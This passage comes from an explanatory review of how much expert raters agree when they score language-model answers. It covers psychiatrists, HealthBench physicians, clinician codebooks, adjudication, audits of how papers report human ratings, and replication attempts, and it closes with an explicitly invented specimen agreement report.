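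The interviews are good evidence that C was following a rule, because that rule would produce almost exactly the scores C gave. Some of the statistical evidence is weaker. C gave a 2 for boundaries in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses. A's score therefore made almost no difference to C's, and the 96% figure is weak evidence of systematic opposition.

The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists agreed a little about which responses were better but differed greatly in how high they scored them. The negative alpha doesn't show that they ranked the responses in opposite orders either, because a difference in scoring level can make alpha negative by itself. If A and B had given every response a 4 and C had given every response a 2, alpha would be −0.5, even though nobody had ranked any response above another.

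The codebook may have caused part of the dispute. It describes a 2 as a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as one that clearly states the model's role and recommends professional care when warranted. A response that recommends professional care and doesn't overstep, but never mentions that it comes from an AI, fits neither description. Such responses were probably common, since C was surprised at how few included the disclaimer. C evidently scored them on the missing disclaimer, while A scored them on the referral.

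The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more if they had been asked two yes/no questions: whether the response says that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help where needed. They could still have disagreed about whether a response that doesn't mention it comes from an AI is good enough. That would be a real difference in standards, but narrower than the boundaries scores suggest.

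### What more raters would settle

Jafari and colleagues report a pooled ICC(2,1) of 0.269 for all eight factors. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 11 psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.80. Reaching the same reliability would take 10 raters for active listening alone and 42 for boundaries. The pooled ICC is higher than six of the eight separate ICCs, probably because it also counts differences between factors as differences between items.

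But a reliable average wouldn't resolve the dispute over disclaimers, because it would mostly measure how many raters in the pool hold each view. If half of all psychiatrists shared A's standard and gave a response a 4, while the other half shared C's and gave it a 2, the average of 42 of them would be very close to 3. In the codebook, a 3 means the response has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive, which neither side believes. If three-quarters of the pool shared A's standard, the same response would score 3.5.

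Such averages can still rank responses if the same people rate all of them, because C's strictness then lowers every score by about the same amount. But if different psychiatrists rate different responses, a response can score lower just because its raters were stricter.

### Five financial experts

Agreement looks even worse in Mohsin (2025), *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*. Five experts rated five models' answers to ten questions about the annual reports of seven large technology companies, using five-point scales for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Alpha ranged from −0.071 to 0.125, and ICC(2,1) from −0.079 to 0.119.

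These five experts were about equally strict, unlike the psychiatrists. Their average scores for the relevance of GPT-4's answers ranged from 4.05 to 4.14. They disagreed about which answers deserved higher scores, and the answers may have differed little, since most of the averages for all models are between 3.5 and 4.5.

The labelling unit may have made this worse. Mohsin reports that each expert rated all 1,050 answers separately, which would give 210 scores per model. But 122 of the 125 published averages are multiples of 1/21, which would be extremely unlikely with 210 scores. One would expect this pattern if each expert gave each model one score for each of the 21 company reports. Each score would then cover ten answers, whose strengths and weaknesses would largely cancel out.

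With only 21 items, an alpha near zero has a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 either way. Mohsin finds higher agreement for relevance and factual accuracy than for clarity and completeness, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The study shows that the experts' scores barely distinguished one item from another, which doesn't mean that the experts had different standards.

### 186 physicians

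HealthBench is a collection of health conversations, with criteria written by physicians, that OpenAI published for testing medical answers. Part of it contains physicians' yes/no verdicts on whether a response meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

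Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model to divide the variance in the verdicts by source. Differences in how often individual physicians said "met" accounted for 2.4%, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians said "met". A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would pass about 82% of cases, and one equally far on the strict side would pass 69%. Still, no physician stood out as C did on boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

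They interpret the remaining 81.8% as disagreement, using two terms from the book *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Pattern noise* means that people react differently to particular cases, and *occasion noise* means that the same person might decide differently on another day. But the statistical model had no term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes differences between responses that raters agree on. For example, if one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, every rater gives the two responses different labels.

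The published figures allow a rough separation of leniency from disagreement over particular cases. Two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases. For yes/no labels, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, which is 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 59% for disagreement over particular cases.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
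|---|---|
| How often the physician says "met" | 2.4% |
| How easy the criterion is to meet | 15.8% |
| Differences between cases that physicians agree on (estimate) | about 23% |
| Disagreement over particular cases (estimate) | about 59% |

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

It was hard to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Disagreement did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties after correction for multiple comparisons, and a model based on simple features such as the length and wording of the text predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

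The clearest predictor of disagreement was missing information. A separate group of physicians had classified some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty. "Reducible" uncertainty meant that the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, for example by asking whether a painkiller is safe with their other tablets without naming the tablets. "Irreducible" uncertainty meant that medicine has no clear answer.

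| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). Irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.82 to 1.25). Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that adding the missing details to test conversations could reduce disagreement, and that better rubrics alone would do little.

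That is plausible, but the odds ratio matches the raw percentages, so it isn't adjusted for the criteria the physicians applied. Conversations with missing details may have had criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the response asked for the right information. The uncertainty labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Filling in the missing details could noticeably reduce disagreement in the affected conversations but leave most disputes in place. It could also remove a useful test, because real users leave out details too.

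### What two verdicts per case can't show

In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict, and no physician saw the same case twice. A disagreement is therefore almost always between one physician and another, and there is no way to tell from the data whether it reflects settled views or a mistake.

Two different situations would both produce disagreement on 22% of cases. In one, physicians split into two equal camps on 44% of the cases and agree on the rest. In the other, all physicians share the same view of every case, but each gives the opposite verdict by mistake 12.6% of the time. If physicians rated the cases again, they would always repeat their verdicts in the first situation but only 78% of the time in the second.

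Averaging ratings from more physicians would even out slips, but where physicians hold different views, it would only measure how many hold each one. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore propose showing physicians the same cases twice to distinguish slips from real differences of opinion. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells) only 53% of the time, so slips could explain a large part of the disagreement. The six physicians in CQA-EVAL repeated too few ratings to show how often they slipped.

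### Two physician cohorts

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, also used yes/no criteria, 30 for each of their Chinese medical cases. Two separate groups of physicians applied them to the same responses by 11 models, which gave 82,500 matched pairs of verdicts. The first group had 90 members, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45, all more senior.

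Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the share of "met" labels that match the other group's label and the same share for "not met" labels. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 for responses by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2, with a mean of 0.772. Both groups marked about half the criteria as met (51.0% and 54.3%), so the mean corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54. The equivalent kappa for HealthBench is about 0.38.

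The groups differed by only about three points in how often they said "met", so seniority made little overall difference to strictness. It is harder to say whether seniority affected agreement, because Zheng and colleagues don't report how often two residents agreed.

They trace much of the low agreement to plausible responses that left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or which patients shouldn't take a drug. One physician can accept an implied warning that another wants stated explicitly. The codebook could specify whether an implied warning is enough.

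The comparison between models also depends on who rated them. The second group had 21 to 31 raters for each of the four models with the highest agreement, but only 4 to 12 for each of the other seven. Kimi K2.5 had only 5, so its low score could partly reflect those raters' habits.

### Why the panel and the pool look so different

The 2.4% from HealthBench is not directly comparable with the psychiatrists' ICCs, because it covers only a physician's overall leniency, while any kind of disagreement can lower an ICC. Among HealthBench cases that share a criterion, a single physician's verdict has an estimated reliability of roughly 0.3, about the same as the psychiatrists' best factor (0.295), so the large pool was not much more reliable than the small panel. The two groups differed mainly in how their members disagreed. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others on particular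 factors, which accounted for much of their disagreement, while the physicians' disagreement varied from case to case.

Some of that contrast comes from the method of analysis. C was strict about disclaimers and lenient about harm, so C's average over all eight factors was only 0.12 points below B's. C would hardly have stood out in an analysis that gave each rater a single leniency value. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for physicians' strictness on particular criteria, it accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variance they had attributed to the criteria. Steady personal standards may therefore account for around 10% of the variance in HealthBench rather than 2.4%.

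The scale can also create disagreement, because raters who like a response equally can still choose different numbers on a five-point scale. A yes/no question removes that difference if both numbers fall on the same side of the cutoff, but it can't remove a dispute like the one over disclaimers. If the psychiatrists had only been asked whether each response deserved at least a 3 for boundaries, A would have said yes to practically all of them and C to at most 8%.

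A panel of three also gives a very uncertain estimate of how much members of a profession differ. If psychiatrists' strictness is normally distributed, the 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about half to more than six times the value observed in a random panel of three. A sample of 186 physicians gives a far more precise estimate.

The subject alone doesn't explain the low agreement, though mental health may be harder to agree on than general medicine. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user, 0.69 for reframing the problem and 0.40 for endorsing the user's view. The last figure is imprecise, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64, but the differences among the three suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question, even within one field.

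### A codebook that settles the question in advance

The company Spring Health had clinicians rate chatbot conversations about suicide risk, the subject on which the psychiatrists had some of their worst disagreements. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) report in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that 15 clinicians gave inconsistent ratings in an early trial. The team revised the codebook and planned more training for raters.

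Agreement was much higher in the next trial, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of the ratings.

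Under this codebook, a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI gets the rating "suboptimal but low potential for harm". This rule settles the question on which A and C disagreed, so clinicians who follow it will agree even if they would have judged the missing reminder differently on their own.

The improvement may have other causes, because the conversations, the raters and the rating options had also changed. All six clinicians worked for the company that developed the codebook, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations. The alpha pools all five dimensions, and agreement varied between them. The trial shows that clinicians with a specific codebook and training can reach high agreement on suicide risk, but not how much the codebook and training each contributed or whether clinicians elsewhere would accept the rules.

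Even with these rules, 27.5% of the pairs of ratings that didn't match had one clinician choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The aggregation rule makes such large disagreements likely because the most serious fault determines the rating on a dimension. A clinician who overlooks one fault can therefore give the best rating where a colleague gives the worst.

### What three raters can establish

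Using a panel of three, Jafari and colleagues showed that qualified psychiatrists with the same codebook can follow different rules consistently over hundreds of responses. They call this an "existence proof" and say that other panels need to repeat it before anyone draws broader conclusions.

A panel of three psychiatrists can't show how common each view is. One of the three insisted on an explicit reminder, but even if they had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of psychiatrists who hold that view would run from about 1% to 91%. Jafari and colleagues instead chose them to differ in specialty, theoretical approach and patients. That was a good way to find disagreement, but it makes disagreement look more common than it would in an ordinary panel.

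Small panels can also miss a view. If a fifth of psychiatrists hold a view, about half of random panels of three will include nobody who holds it.

With only three psychiatrists, the study also cannot show where their standards come from. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so the effect of C's cultural orientation cannot be separated from that of C's personality or training. The interviews help, but the psychiatrists were explaining ratings they had already given. None of them rated a response twice, so the study has no direct measure of how much of the disagreement was error.

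The study could have collected the same number of scores by having 24 psychiatrists rate the same 45 responses, instead of having three rate 360 each. That design would have addressed a different question, which is how common a view is among psychiatrists. If eight of the 24 had insisted on the reminder, the interval for the share of all psychiatrists who would do so would have been about 16% to 55%. The responses would have been much less varied, with only four or five on each of the ten topics.

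### The case for adjudication

Adjudication means settling a disputed label through discussion, a vote or a senior expert's decision. The practical argument for it is that most uses of ratings require a single label. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had two physicians judge whether model responses met the new criteria. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. A group that included physicians reviewed and settled the rest, which would otherwise have provided no clear standard for testing a model judge.

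Many disputes have a right answer. A rater may have missed a sentence or remembered an old guideline, and a colleague can point this out. Other disputes expose a gap in the codebook, which the team can fill before the raters continue.

The method of adjudication matters less when the raters already share a standard. In Bentley and colleagues' trial, one psychologist and two other clinicians rated each conversation. The psychologist disagreed with the other two in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, when about 38 would be expected if all three were equally likely to dissent, so the majority label nearly always matched the psychologist's. A GPT-4o judge had an alpha of 0.81 with the majority label and 0.80 with the psychologist's.

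Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that there may be no correct answer to find. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They also argue that long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that someone would have to give up a defensible clinical standard.

The argument is strong on whether a response needs an explicit reminder, but weaker for the ratings as a whole. Jafari and colleagues never had the psychiatrists discuss their disputed scores, so they can't know how many would have changed. An adjudication round on even 30 responses would have shown how often the psychiatrists disagreed because they had overlooked something or read the codebook differently, and how often they still disagreed after correcting for that.

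### The case for keeping every rater's label

A project can calculate an average or a majority from individual labels, but it can't recover the labels from the result. If it keeps the labels, it can check whether a model judge that departs from the majority has made a mistake or agrees with a minority of physicians. For this reason, Borgohain and Mariathas recommend reporting a model's results separately for undisputed and disputed cases.

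Discarding disputed items is a poor substitute for studying them. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge on 576 pairs of medical answers for which all the clinicians who compared them had the same preference. The judge's kappa with the clinicians was 0.583. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge recognises clear differences, but it doesn't measure how the judge handles comparisons that divided clinicians, where its choice may matter most. On safety, the clinicians' kappa with one another was only 0.306. The prevalence effect may explain part of that, if they often considered both answers equally safe.

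Jafari and colleagues also want raters to declare their clinical approach before they start, so that developers can see which standard each score reflects. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to raters whose approach suits its work. This weighting would need several raters for each approach, because with only one, a project would again confuse the approach with the person. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose developers may not know whether the next user is in crisis or only curious.

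The two approaches are compatible. Hisada and colleagues settled their disputes and released the physicians' revisions to the criteria, with the reasons for them. A project can do the same with ratings by publishing each rater's original label, the final label and the reason for any change. If a rater had overlooked a sentence, the final label is better. If the conversation lacked a detail that the verdict depends on, the project can add it and collect new ratings.

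When raters still disagree about standards, the published result should include the split. For the disclaimers, it would report how many responses included a reminder that they came from an AI, and how many psychiatrists considered the reminder essential. Developers would then have to choose how strict to make a chatbot's boundaries, a choice that an average of 3 out of 5 would hide. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may keep people from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but may also drive away those who have little other support.

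## Audits of how papers report human ratings

Readers can weigh a disagreement between raters only if they know how many raters took part, how the researchers chose them and how often they differed. Some researchers have checked which of these details published papers include. Others have tried to repeat published evaluations, which can also uncover mistakes that aren't visible in the papers.

### What authors write down

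*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audits 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP) published between 2018 and 2025. A task is one set of instructions that people applied to one set of data, such as rating a model's summaries or labelling posts for a new dataset. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in 26 categories covering the task, agreement, workload, recruitment, pay, demographics and quality control. The table gives shares calculated from the published counts.

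| Detail reported | All tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the raters came from | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Number of raters per item | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| Total number of raters | 63% | 49% | 68% |
| Pay, or that raters were unpaid | 56% | 37% | 63% |
| Name of an agreement measure | 40% | 34% | 42% |
| Codebook, complete enough to reuse | 34% | 20% | 40% |
| How disagreements became a final label | 24% | 23% | 24% |
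| Rater training | 19% | 13% | 21% |

Some of the 60% of tasks without an agreement measure had only one rater, so agreement couldn't be measured. In another 303 tasks, people wrote text instead of labelling it. Without those 303, 55% of tasks still had no named measure. The share of tasks with a reported agreement value can't be much above 40%, although one of the paper's tables lists it as over 99%. That figure is presumably a coding error, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves conclude that values are often missing.

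Papers reported percent agreement for only 161 of the 1,062 tasks (15%) for which they named an agreement measure. Without percent agreement or the label counts, readers can't tell whether a low kappa comes from frequent disagreement or from the prevalence effect.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also gave each task a reporting score, the share of applicable details that its paper reported. A task with six of 12 applicable details reported scores 0.5. Studies with a single rater are not penalised for omitting agreement, and studies of subjective topics such as hate speech must also describe the raters' backgrounds. The score weights every detail equally, so a paper can make up for a missing agreement measure by reporting the raters' education.

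Average scores rose until 2021 and then began to level off. The Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for authors in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Reporting was already improving before the checklist, so the gains in the table can't be credited to it.

Papers that collected labels to build a dataset consistently reported more than papers that had people evaluate a model. A task's purpose was a much better predictor than its year of whether the paper reported quality checks. Part of this gap may be legitimate, because a study that averages ratings doesn't need to resolve disagreements. But evaluation studies also reported recruitment and pay less often, and averaging doesn't explain that. The overall shares in the table probably overstate how much studies that rate model answers report.

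These omissions also make it harder to check model judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. In 2025, 46% of papers used model judges and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked a model judge against people.

### How well the auditors agreed

Agreement among the auditors themselves was modest. To test the extraction, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people code each of 72 tasks by hand. The coders chose the same value 79.2% of the time, with an average alpha of 0.585. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call this agreement "decent", but the alpha is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

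Agreement varied widely by category. Alpha was 0.82 for the agreement measure and 0.74 for pay, but 0.52 for how disagreements were settled and 0.33 for whether the codebook was complete enough to reuse. The codebook row in the table is therefore much less certain than the pay row. The average also includes a 1.0 for political orientation, although no paper in the sample reported it and alpha is undefined when every label is the same. Without that category, the average falls to 0.57.

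The test set was also easier than the full collection, because the researchers kept only 41 of the 61 papers they started with. They dropped those in which coders couldn't agree on the number of tasks and some with complicated designs. Gemini agreed with the final labels 79.9% of the time (alpha 0.606) and with the individual coders' original labels 74.8% of the time (alpha 0.602). The second figure is the fairer comparison with human agreement. Gemini was roughly as reliable as another human coder, which is good enough for identifying broad trends but not for judging a single paper.

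Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 papers on long-form generation for a smaller audit, *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, and found that about half included guidelines for raters. They counted any mention of guidelines. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a lower share, possibly because they required enough detail to repeat the task. In a check of only five papers, Mei and colleagues' coders agreed on 81% of yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

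Medical studies that hire experts don't necessarily report more about their ratings. In their review of earlier work, Bologna and colleagues counted 14 clinical studies with expert ratings. Four reported agreement between raters and one released its ratings, but none did both. These studies aren't a random sample of medical research, but they suggest that readers often have to take expert ratings on trust.

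### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for human evaluations that several laboratories could repeat. They found 177 candidate papers from 2018 to 2022. They removed papers without a suitable evaluation and papers whose evaluations would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors, which left 116.

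In 59 of the 116 papers, the researchers couldn't tell how many raters had taken part, and in 37 they couldn't tell what kind of people the raters were. Fewer than 5% of the papers contained or linked to enough information to repeat the experiments. The researchers wrote to every paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many of those who replied couldn't help, most often because they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. The researchers ended up with complete information for experiments from 15 papers (13%).

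Belz and colleagues got a similar result in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023). They drew 20 papers at random and found both the texts that raters saw and the rating form for only one of them. The number of raters was clear for 14 of the 26 experiments in those papers, but only three made clear whether raters received instructions.

With complete information, Belz and colleagues found further problems. They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Some authors had published wrong figures or failed to randomise the order of items as they intended. Others had used a preferred rater's scores instead of an average. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported flaws in every experiment they had selected. One kind of flaw they found, loading the wrong system's outputs, would invalidate any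 rating.

Repeat experiments have had mixed results. In the 2023 review, none of the five repeats that allowed a comparison reproduced the full ranking of systems, although the ranking held on three individual criteria. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, compiled 26 rating experiments that laboratories had repeated since 2023. They measured how far each system's scores varied between the original and the repeats, relative to the average score. By their cut-offs, reproducibility was good for eight experiments, medium for 13 and poor for five.

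One of the poor results concerned factual truth. In each study, two raters checked three systems' definitions of scientific terms for errors, and could look things up online.

| Definitions marked as containing an error | SVM | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by both raters | 16% | 33% | 67% |
| Repeat, by both raters | 57% | 51% | 54% |
| Original, by at least one rater | 38% | 52% | 86% |
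| Repeat, by at least one rater | 78% | 78% | 78% |

In the original study, SVM made by far the fewest errors. In the repeat, it either made the most or tied with the others, depending on the aggregation rule.

This would have been hard to predict from the agreement within each study. The difference between the "at least one" and "both" figures is the share of definitions on which the raters disagreed. Assuming equal numbers of definitions per system, the original raters agreed on 80% of definitions (Fleiss' kappa about 0.60) and the new raters on 76% (about 0.47). Each pair agreed moderately well, but the two pairs applied different standards. The new raters were stricter overall and barely distinguished between the systems.

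Belz and colleagues ran the same task with language models, which ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters had. They consider the original result more likely to be right, though the models could share the original raters' mistakes.

Other results held up much better. The ranking of four paraphrasing systems stayed the same in two repeats of a comparison. In each repeat, 120 raters chose which of two texts was closer in meaning to the original. In a readability study, five new raters scored every system 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked the systems in the same order. The new raters seem to have been stricter, which would matter to a project with a pass mark of 4.

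Results tended to be more reproducible when studies used more raters, fewer response options and comparisons instead of scores. These features often occurred together, so the repeats can't show which of them helped. But even with more than 130 raters in each study, counts of contradicted facts varied greatly between studies, though small differences would look large relative to the average if the counts were low.

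A failed replication is hard to explain without the original raters' individual responses. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, couldn't reproduce a set of fluency ratings. They had no access to those responses, so they couldn't check whether one or two unusual raters had produced the original result.

### Good reporting and good ratings

An audit covers only what a paper reports, so raters may have been trained even if the paper doesn't mention it, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge. Complete reporting also doesn't guarantee good ratings. CQA-EVAL names its coefficient and gives the values, which would earn it credit in any audit, but its high agreement on correctness may mostly reflect how rarely physicians objected. The Icelandic reviewers' overlap was small, but readers know this only because the researchers reported it.

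Even a successful repeat can't show that the result is right, because the new raters may share the first group's errors.

### A specimen agreement report

In a made-up example, researchers collect 300 model answers to questions about medicines and have pharmacists label six sentences in each. The pharmacists see the whole answer and give each chosen sentence two yes/no labels, one for whether it is correct under current prescribing guidelines and one for whether it helps the asker decide what to do. For 100 of the answers, two pharmacists label the chosen sentences independently.

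| 600 sentences with two raters | Both yes | Both no | Split | Percent agreement | Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 552 | 18 | 30 | 95% | 0.52 (0.35 to 0.69) |
| Helps the asker? | 390 | 120 | 90 | 85% | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.70) |

An adequate report would include this table and the following details.

| Item | Specimen entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
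| Raters and selection | Six hospital pharmacists, chosen from nine applicants by a 40-sentence test that two senior colleagues marked; two hours of training | Any pharmacist would agree this well |
| Overlap | Two raters for 600 sentences, from 100 answers drawn at random; one rater for the other 1,200 | Every label had a second opinion |
| Label distribution | 5.5% of correctness labels and 27.5% of helpfulness labels were "no" | High agreement means that raters recognise the same errors |
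| Percent agreement | 95% for correctness and 85% for helpfulness, before any discussion | An alpha of 0.52 means that raters disagreed half the time |
| Coefficient and interval | Nominal alpha for each dimension, with intervals from resampling whole answers | One coefficient covers both dimensions, or the gap between them is certain |
| Aggregation rule | One incorrect sentence fails an answer; helpfulness is the share of sentences that help | The share of failed answers is the share of incorrect sentences |
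| Disputes | A senior pharmacist checked the 30 splits on correctness against the guidelines; each split on helpfulness counts as half | The agreement figures describe the final labels |
| Raw labels | A public file with the answers, codebook, original and final labels, and an anonymous number for each rater | The raters shared a standard, when one of them gave most of the "no" labels |

The intervals come from resampling whole answers because sentences in the same answer aren't independent. Treating them as independent would narrow the interval for correctness to about 0.37 to 0.67.

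Readers can also use the counts to work out how often raters confirmed each other's objections. The pharmacists gave 66 "no" labels for correctness, and 36 (55%) matched the other rater's label. For helpfulness, 240 of 330 "no" labels matched (73%). At the correctness rate, a second pharmacist would have confirmed only about half of the "incorrect" labels in the 200 answers with one rater. Under the aggregation rule, however, a single such label is enough to fail an answer.
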